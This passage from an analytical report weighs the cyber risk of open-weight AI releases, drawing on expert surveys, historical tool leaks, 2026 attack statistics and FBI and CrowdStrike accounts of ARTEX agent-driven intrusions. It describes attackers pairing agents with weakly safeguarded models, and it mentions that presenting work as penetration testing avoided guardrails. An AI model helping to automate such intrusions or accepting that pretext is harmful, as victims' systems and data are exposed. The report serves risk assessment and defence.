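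The study's "state of the art" is also out of date. It is based on October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and a version of OpenAI's Codex solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Attackers can now download GLM-5.3, which has built working attacks on recent versions of Firefox. The study's estimates for a model that solves every benchmark task may better reflect the present. Those estimates are higher but less certain, because the human experts gave much wider ranges when they had to imagine abilities that no model had yet shown.

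Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses, including AI-assisted patching and monitoring, out of their estimate because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Project Glasswing's slow progress with open-source maintainers partly supports that expectation, but leaving out those responses will probably make estimates of long-term damage too high.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

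Halstead and Righetti, of the research nonprofit GovAI, studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, which are one rare but very destructive type of attack, instead of nine common ones. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, in 2017.

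They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm today is building what they call an elite exploit. It must work without the victim doing anything, run the attacker's code remotely with at least an administrator's permissions, and affect more than ten million systems. Most of the people they surveyed agreed that this step is much harder than the others. A model that removed this obstacle could therefore sharply increase the risk of a worm, whereas an attack on a power grid also requires many other skills.

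The study estimates what the risk would be if a test at the end of 2025 had shown that access to leading AI models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Survey respondents put the number of such hackers between 10,000 and 100,000, so about 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain this ability. Most would not want to release a worm, but individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder.

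Halstead and Righetti assume by default that the developer has published the model's weights without safeguards, so their study is closer than SaferAI's to the situation after an unsafeguarded release. But they compare this with a world in which AI stops improving. The added risk they estimate therefore includes the effect of a more capable model as well as the effect of publishing it.

#### From the chance of a worm to expected damage

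The researchers divide attackers into five classes by skill. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch a worm in the next year by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks:

Chance of a worm = 1 − the product of each class's chance of not attacking

With invented yearly chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 4% for the five classes, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 18.6%. If a worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is about $1.86 billion a year. If a new model raises the second class's chance from 2% to 20%, the overall chance rises to about 33.5% and the expected damage to about $3.35 billion, so the model adds about $1.5 billion a year in expected damage.

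The result depends heavily on the damage figure. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. Security has improved since then, and Windows 10 already blocked or limited both worms. Halstead and Righetti used a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the survey-based calculations.

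#### What the respondents predicted

Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The first round, in summer 2025, had eight experts and 13 superforecasters. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had four experts and 13 superforecasters. The researchers recruited the experts partly for convenience, so the experts' median estimate may not represent the wider field.

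In the risk model, which uses respondents' estimates of ability and willingness, releasing cyber-capable AI models without safeguards would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the risk directly, release without safeguards roughly tripled their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. It also raised their median estimate of total damage from all worms that year two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The direct damage estimate is higher partly because it includes later worms as well as the first.

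Respondents estimated how much two alternatives would help compared with publishing the model without safeguards, which was the most relevant question for a release decision. One alternative was to host the model with safeguards, and the other was to give vetted defenders unrestricted access for four months before releasing the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each alternative to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

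Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Some argued that publishing the weights after four months would undo much of the benefit. Others doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, and events in 2026 support that doubt. Project Glasswing's head start was slightly longer, but it was still too short for maintainers to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

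#### Has AI met the condition?

The median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. They think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would already meet the condition.

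GLM-5.3 comes close to that description, since its exploit-building scores are similar to Mythos Preview's. But its attacks on Firefox don't count as elite exploits, because the victim had to open a web page and the attack read a file instead of taking over the machine with an administrator's permissions. The condition also concerns what moderately skilled people can do with a model in three months, which a benchmark doesn't measure. The danger covered by the survey's estimates is therefore closer than respondents expected, but this evidence doesn't show that it has arrived.

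Halstead and Righetti expect the added risk from worms to be highest in the first two weeks to three months after a release, because AI does little to get patches installed faster. After six to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. A release could therefore be dangerous for a few months even if it eventually makes worms less likely, and a yearly average can hide both effects.

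### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues want to replace fixed thresholds with risk estimates that researchers can update as new evidence arrives. They propose Bayesian networks, which represent each uncertain factor as a node and use arrows to show which factors affect others. In the phishing example they sketch, the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network in its calculations, with benchmark scores as the starting nodes.

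Their network is an illustration, not a risk estimate, but some of the evidence they collected shows how an estimate could work. In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-written phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. If a company's filter let through 5% of ordinary phishing emails and 8% of AI-written ones, an ordinary phishing email would have a 0.6% chance of reaching an employee and getting a click. An AI-written one would have about a 4.3% chance, roughly seven times as high.

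Researchers can also use the calculation in reverse, to estimate what probably caused an attack. If AI writes 30% of phishing emails and an employee clicks on a phishing email, there is about a 76% chance that AI wrote it. An investigator could lower that figure after learning that the email was full of spelling mistakes.

If a better filter let through only 1% of the AI-written emails, their overall success rate would fall to 0.54%, slightly below that of ordinary phishing. This is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms in the same research. But attackers would adapt to such a filter, and a small company might not have one.

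A network like this could include a model's accessibility, which SaferAI left out and which Jackson and colleagues list among the factors that affect phishing risk. Researchers could give that node separate values for a vetted hosted model, a poorly protected service and a downloadable model, and keep everything else the same. The difference in estimated risk would probably be small for phishing and larger for building exploits, which safeguards block more often.

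The main difficulty is finding reliable numbers for the network's nodes. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The increase started before most criminals could use a capable language model, so the count alone can't show how much AI contributed. Security companies may also overstate threats their products address. A network that combines such figures can look more precise than the evidence justifies, and someone has to keep updating both the numbers and the links between them.

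### When profits and defences respond to attacks

SaferAI's approach multiplies four factors, which works best if a change in one doesn't affect the others. One objection is that in cybercrime the factors do affect each other. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more people may try it, and if losses then grow, victims will spend more on defence. The easiest targets may also run out, and governments may intervene.

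Attackers' and defenders' responses to AI can change the number of successful attacks more than AI's direct effect does. Suppose AI doubles an attack's chance of success. With a fixed number of attempts, the number of successful attacks also doubles. If higher profits then attract five times as many attempts, successes rise to ten times the original level. If victims improve their defences enough to cut the chance of success by three-quarters, successes fall to 2.5 times the original level. An expert who estimates factors such as the number of attempts and the chance of success separately could miss both responses.

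Critics of the approach would therefore rather give experts a full description of a model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. An expert who knows how criminals and companies react can account for those reactions without putting each one into a formula.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their models are static and treat the factors as independent. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could make the results worse. They also argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and make disagreements easier to understand. Experts who estimate total damage may give different answers because they have imagined different attacks, and asking them all about the same step avoids this problem.

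This is a good reason to ask narrow questions, but not to rely on them alone. Experts might agree about every step and still disagree about the total because they expect different reactions from criminals and defenders. Multiplying their answers would then hide the most important disagreement. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to check one method against the other, but have lacked the time and money.

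GovAI's worm study used both, and the results were broadly similar in size. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the same small group supplied most of the estimates after reading the same briefing. Halstead and Righetti avoided part of the problem by modelling only the first major worm. That attack might lead companies to improve their security or inspire other people to copy it, and they didn't think they could predict which effect would be stronger.

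The objection matters more for estimates of the number of attacks than for estimates of the chance that one succeeds. An AI model's ability to break into a particular network depends mostly on the model and the network, but a criminal's decision to attack depends on the expected profit, which changes as other people attack and defend. Estimates of the increase in attacks should therefore have wider ranges than estimates of success. Researchers can test them against later attack records. If researchers predict a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded yearly damage barely changes, at least one of their assumptions is probably wrong.

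## What attack records show after earlier leaks and after the 2026 releases

Attackers got powerful tools for free several times before anyone could download a capable AI model. In a few of these cases, researchers counted attacks before and after the tools became available, which gives a rough idea of how quickly criminals adopt new tools.

### Flaws that became public

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of malware variants exploiting them by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

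Security software recognises an attack more easily once the flaw it uses has a name, so better detection may explain part of the increase. The researchers reduced this problem by searching old records for files that Symantec only later recognised as malicious, and even the smallest rise in variants is hard to explain by better detection alone. The variants were different files that used the same few flaws, so the variety of attacks grew less than the number of variants did.

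### Mirai, EternalBlue and leaked ransomware builders

Mirai is malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar devices by trying default passwords, then uses them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hacker forum at the end of September 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that Mirai controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices before the release and about 600,000 at its peak in late November. By the end of February 2017, the number had fallen to around 100,000.

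The number of people running Mirai grew more than the number of infected devices. The operators were competing for the same badly protected devices, which probably limited growth in infections. The researchers identified 33 sets of control servers with no infrastructure in common and counted more than 15,000 attack commands in five months. Targets ranged from game servers to a Liberian telecoms company. Infections peaked in November after one operator added a way to infect home routers that the original code lacked, so publishing the code mattered partly because it let other people improve it.

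EternalBlue is a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency is widely believed to have built. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. The WannaCry worm used it 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya used it in June. Nobody has a reliable count of attacks from before the leak, when the exploit's users were keeping it secret. In 2018, more than a year after the patch, the security company ESET was detecting more attempts to use EternalBlue than at the height of WannaCry.

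Ransomware builders are programs that let a criminal enter a ransom note and a few settings and get working ransomware. Someone leaked the builder for LockBit 3.0, then the leading ransomware brand, in September 2022. The security company Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples in 2023 and found that 312 came from leaked builders. Many of the ransom notes didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders had written them. The 2021 leak of the Babuk ransomware had led to at least ten new families of ransomware for VMware servers by 2023, according to SentinelOne, another security company. Babuk was still in use in August 2026, when a China-linked group deployed it through a newly patched VMware flaw, according to CybelAngel's *Cyber Roundup*.

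The builder leaks produced more gangs with different names, but these gangs shared much of their encryption code. Neither the number of gangs nor the number of distinct encryption programs measures how many attacks the leaks added, because some people who used a leaked builder would otherwise have rented ransomware from an existing gang.

### How a downloadable model differs from a leaked tool

An exploit works on fewer machines as people install the patch, but a model can build a new exploit for the next flaw, as GLM-5.3 did for six successive versions of Firefox. A decline like the one after Mirai's peak might therefore not follow a model release, or might come only once most software is much harder to attack.

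Attacks may take longer to begin after a model release than after the EternalBlue leak. EternalBlue worked on the day it leaked, while someone with GLM-5.3 still needs computing power, a suitable flaw and costly preparation like Epoch AI's for its Firefox experiment. A model can also help a hospital find and fix flaws, whereas EternalBlue was useful to it only for testing its own machines.

Attackers' use of a released model is also harder to track than their use of leaked code. Antonakakis and colleagues could count the devices infected with Mirai because every copy scanned the internet in a recognisable way. But two attackers who use the same model to write different programs may leave no trace in common.

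### Attack statistics from before the 2026 releases

The main yearly statistics end before the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so they provide only a baseline. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and VulnCheck keeps a broader list. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counts phishing attacks, and the company Chainalysis traces ransom payments in cryptocurrency.

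| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws added to the official US list | 186 in 2024 | 245 in 2025 | CISA |
| Flaws first reported as exploited | 768 in 2024 | 884 in 2025 | VulnCheck |
| Share of those exploited by the day of disclosure | 24% in 2024 | 29% in 2025 | VulnCheck |
| Phishing attacks in a quarter | 1.13 million, spring 2025 | 0.89 million, summer 2025 | Anti-Phishing Working Group |
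| Ransom payments | $1.25 billion in 2023 | $814 million in 2024 | Chainalysis |

The two lists of exploited flaws grew by 32% and 15% over the same year, so a change of that size in 2026 could come from how an organisation compiles its list. The number of attacks can also rise while the money they bring in falls. In 2024, gangs named more victims on their websites than in any earlier year, but ransom payments fell by about a third.

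The number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks. In 2025, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained about 48,000 entries, while CISA added only 245 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, or roughly one for every 200 new entries. Researchers using AI could double the number of disclosed flaws without causing any more attacks. Lists of exploited flaws don't count attacks either, since a flaw that one spy agency uses once gets one entry, the same as a flaw that criminals use a million times.

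Attackers were also getting faster well before these releases. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. If the time fell again in 2026, that could be the old trend continuing.

### The first figures for 2026

Sandle (2026), in *Ransomware's invisible majority*, reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims, meaning attacks that gangs say they carried out but that had not become public. Smaller businesses are a particular concern. But gangs sometimes exaggerate or name the same victim twice, and gangs that only steal data can add claims faster than those that also encrypt it. The figure also doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

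Daily victim counts vary too much to show the effect of one model release. Ransomware.live, a site that tracks gangs' announcements, recorded 52 victims on Friday 14 August 2026, 18 on Saturday and 40 on Sunday. The gang Qilin accounted for 19 of Sunday's 40. A gang that posts a backlog of old victims on one day can nearly double that day's total, so researchers would need months of data from before and after a release, preferably sorted by the date of the break-in.

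Individual cases of fast exploitation are also hard to interpret. Field Effect's *Critical GitLab vulnerability exploited days after disclosure* (2026) describes attempts to exploit a flaw in GitLab, a system that companies use to store and manage source code. Researchers reported them on 20 August, and the VMware attack with Babuk came to light in the same week. Both happened before Z.ai posted GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so attackers could already exploit new flaws within days without GLM-5.3, though they could have used an earlier model.

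### Lambert's argument of 6 October

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, made the best-known argument that warnings about them had gone too far. He published it in April as *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter, Interconnects. But he also called an open-weight model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than earlier scares, because the threat to computer systems was less hypothetical than the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons had been.

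On 6 October, 39 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that the model had reached the level of ability that made people afraid of Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in incidents, but thought it would look like an acceleration rather than a step change.

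He was answering several warnings from April, which Lambert (2026) quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*:

- The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster".
- Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
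- The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" against nearly every program in use, and added, "It would be chaos."

Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two. He treats all three as a prediction that open-weight models would cause substantial, unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure, and said they were set up to be wrong. But Anthropic gave no date and said only that the fallout could be severe, so a September without severe harm doesn't refute its warning. Wiblin's warning was about criminals having Mythos in April, and that scenario was never tested.

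GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and companies such as Mozilla used that time to fix many flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those fixes existed. What happened in the autumn therefore shows at best that the world can cope with such a model after several months of preparation, which is a weaker claim than Lambert's.

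The lack of a known attack was also weak evidence. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, also reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, but points out that an attack can happen without anyone tying it to a model. As an invented example, suppose the release led to ten serious attacks a month and investigators publicly linked one in ten to the model by the end of the period. There would have been about 13 attacks in 39 days, with a 27% chance that none was publicly linked to the model. At one serious attack a month, that chance would have been 88%. The lack of a public link is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence against a moderate one.

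Lambert's claim that closed models were used in most of the AI-assisted attacks on public record is better supported. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs of the prompts that attackers had typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which all rely on cloud-based AI. The logs are unusually direct evidence because they came from the attackers' own machines. They show heavy use of closed models, but a study of cloud tools can't measure how many other attackers were running models privately. Lambert also conceded that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

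### "Black October"

Two weeks later there was a rush of serious flaws and break-ins that people began calling "Black October". In *AISN #84*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe an unusually high number of serious risks and incidents and attribute them to AI finding vulnerabilities and helping hackers exploit them. They also report growing worries about a "hackpocalypse" that could disable large parts of the internet. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) covered the resulting argument the same day.

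The most alarming flaw was in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use it to take over the computer running a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found the flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. It was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody considered it important. The software engineer Dan Lorenc said his team heard that a PHP problem was coming and found the same flaw that night, using a leading model and a very simple prompt.

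PHP's developers planned to publish the fix on 21 October, but it came out more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since at least 17 October. The attackers had therefore found it themselves or learned of it before the announcement, and Mowshowitz does not identify any model they used. If they found it independently, they didn't need the published fix to attack, and keeping the flaw secret for longer would have left every site exposed.

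The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts while it waited for the patch, and several other sites went offline as a precaution. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, was attacked soon after the announcement and briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for older versions of PHP and ran simulated attacks with local models before bringing the site back. A count of successful attacks would miss most of this disruption, and counting outages instead would include many sites that nobody had attacked.

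Some of the month's events were certainly break-ins. Wiz linked nine disclosed incidents at platforms for AI developers, and *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes them as part of a trend in attacks by AI agents. "Black October" therefore covers flaws that researchers found with closed models, attacks by people using unknown tools, and attacks that show signs of AI agents. Neither kind of attack is automatically evidence about open weights.

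### Lambert's revision of 30 October

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast from 25 October, Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, asked whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

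He still distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. So far, he argued, the chaos had been confined to organisations running large digital products. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals amid reports of a huge theft, he noted, but he considered crypto a poor indicator because the industry has always had many hacks. He also pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox attack would need a victim to visit a malicious website, so finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm.

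The revision changed Lambert's description of the harm more than his estimate of its cause. This is reasonable, because the most dramatic event of the month involved a flaw that people found with a closed model. Still, his argument from the absence of reported attacks in September is now weaker. If he had written three weeks later, the same test would have been much less reassuring, which is a good reason not to rely on such a short window.

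### Attacks that used open-weight models

The strongest evidence that attackers use open-weight models comes from cases involving ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI agents carry out penetration tests. The user connects ARTEX to a model, which can be hosted, such as Claude or GPT, or open-weight, such as GLM or Kimi. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it in October, but by then other people had copies.

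In its 13 November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says criminals and other attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. After a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of those customers' systems. The FBI doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded, so they are evidence only of a high attack frequency.

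The FBI also found that Chinese models were the ones attackers had most often connected to the ARTEX installations it analysed, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to their balance of abilities, their low cost, and the lack of visible guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing. This is some of the best evidence so far that weak safeguards affect attackers' choice of model. It doesn't show how much each reason mattered, and a cheap model with good safeguards might have attracted some of the same people.

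The most detailed single case comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and over 11 days it used one of its control servers to attack entities in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and thinks the group probably broke into a third. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises the findings.

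CrowdStrike identified the models with confidence because the control server sometimes exposed its own files, including transcripts of the agents' work. The group's identity is less certain, since no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account when Bot Mutiny covered it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained similar records from a different campaign after an agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed its session logs and settings. From these, Unit 42 found that the attacker used several AI platforms but relied mainly on DeepSeek during the attack.

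| Case | Model | How investigators know | Attribution to an open-weight developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda espionage, October 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Agent transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered | Strong |
| Campaign using an exposed agent | Mainly DeepSeek | Session logs and settings that Unit 42 read | Strong |
| ARTEX installations run by attackers | Mostly DeepSeek Flash | FBI analysis, without published counts | Good for the overall pattern |
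| South Korean financial institutions | Not named in the FBI alert | Use of ARTEX | Weak |
| ConnectWise customers | Not named in the FBI alert | Use of ARTEX | Weak |
| PHP attacks from 17 October | Unknown | None | None |

Even the strong cases don't show that publishing the weights made the attack possible. DeepSeek also offers its models through a cheap hosted service, and the published accounts don't say that the attackers ran the weights on their own hardware. Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then spending the stolen credit on searches for more keys. Those attackers were plainly using hosted models. A poorly protected hosted service is still an unsafeguarded release, so the ARTEX cases are good evidence about missing safeguards but much weaker evidence about the effect of open weights.

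The ARTEX intrusions also involve cheaper models than the ones that caused the most concern. They used DeepSeek Flash rather than the model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and many needed no new exploit. Arete, a company that responds to break-ins, says the attackers' core behaviour resembles that in earlier intrusions, because they still look for exposed interfaces, guest accounts with too many permissions and weak logins. Techniques have therefore changed little, although the FBI says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Attackers may be using familiar methods against a wider variety of targets, much as Verizon's analysis of banned Claude accounts suggested.

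### November and December

The number of ARTEX installations kept rising after the developer removed the original on 8 October. By early November, the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 consoles (the pages from which people control ARTEX) open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites 8,427 consoles in data from 1 June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. That count includes consoles that may have since gone offline, so the two figures don't by themselves show a fivefold rise.

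About 90% of the consoles in the larger count appeared in the last seven weeks. Something similar happened with Mirai, when other people began running copies of the published code. But some of the new consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, who had reason to try ARTEX after the FBI warned about it. The count may also miss consoles behind firewalls, which can't be detected from outside.

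Attackers also began using modified versions. In November, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reported that they were using one of these, AntiFox, to look for login details and break into Amazon cloud accounts. McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz wrote on 23 November of "explosive growth" in successful agent-driven attacks over the preceding weeks. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and the phrase doesn't give a number of attacks, but the company also had one operator's leaked logs and could compare them with what the victim saw.

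A run of outages in mid-November that affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks also led to speculation about ARTEX. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, and that technical problems explained several. In the same period, hackers put malicious code on websites belonging to at least 178 organisations by exploiting a flaw at Optimizely, whose software the sites used. An analyst could record this as one attack or as 178, and the choice would change a monthly total more than most plausible effects of AI would.

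The latest official statement is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. It extends the warning about ARTEX to a class of AI attack tools that it says attackers have used since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. It gives no incident count. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and CISA said the same week that it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies.

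The later evidence suggests that attacks have changed considerably. AI agents are now part of serious attacks in several countries, and attackers often connect them to models with weak safeguards. However, the evidence still includes no publicly confirmed case in which an attacker needed GLM-5.3's weights, and none of the power or water failures described in the most worrying forecasts.

### Why the records cannot yet settle the matter

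Investigators learn which model an attacker used mainly when the attacker makes a mistake. Vapor Panda exposed its transcripts, and the agent in Unit 42's case published its own files. A more careful group running GLM-5.3 on private hardware would leave no such evidence. According to the FBI, some ARTEX attacks include the word "artex" in their traffic, which makes them easy to identify until someone changes the word. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and well-known tools.

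Some attacks may also be missing from the records because too little time has passed to detect them. On 5 December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 99 days, about a third of the average length of the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş studied. A spy who broke into a network in September may still be there. Criminals who want a ransom reveal themselves sooner, so early records will tend to overstate the share of financially motivated attacks relative to espionage.

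Publicity changes what people report. After an FBI alert, defenders search their records for ARTEX and find intrusions they would previously have called ordinary hacking. If investigators recognised AI in 10% of the attacks that involved it before the alert and 40% after it, the recorded number would quadruple even if the actual number stayed the same. An August attack discovered in November could also look like part of a November wave, unless records list the date of the attack separately from the date of discovery.

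If attacks rose in the autumn, several other things that happened at almost the same time as the open-weight releases could have contributed. Closed models improved, and people used one of them to find the PHP flaw. ARTEX became available in the summer. Anonymous accounts published large collections of working exploits without warning the vendors. LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026) describes one of these collections. An attack that used a published exploit would look much like one that used an exploit built by a model.

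Everyone on the internet could download GLM-5.3 on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of attackers or victims to compare against. Researchers could make a partial comparison by testing GLM-5.3 on a large set of patched flaws and separating those it could exploit from those it couldn't. Suppose attacks on the flaws it could exploit rose from 100 a month before the release to 180 after it, while attacks on the others rose from 100 to 150. The extra 30 attacks a month would be a rough estimate of the model's effect. However, flaws that are easy for GLM-5.3 are probably easy for people and closed models too, so some of those attacks might have happened without it.
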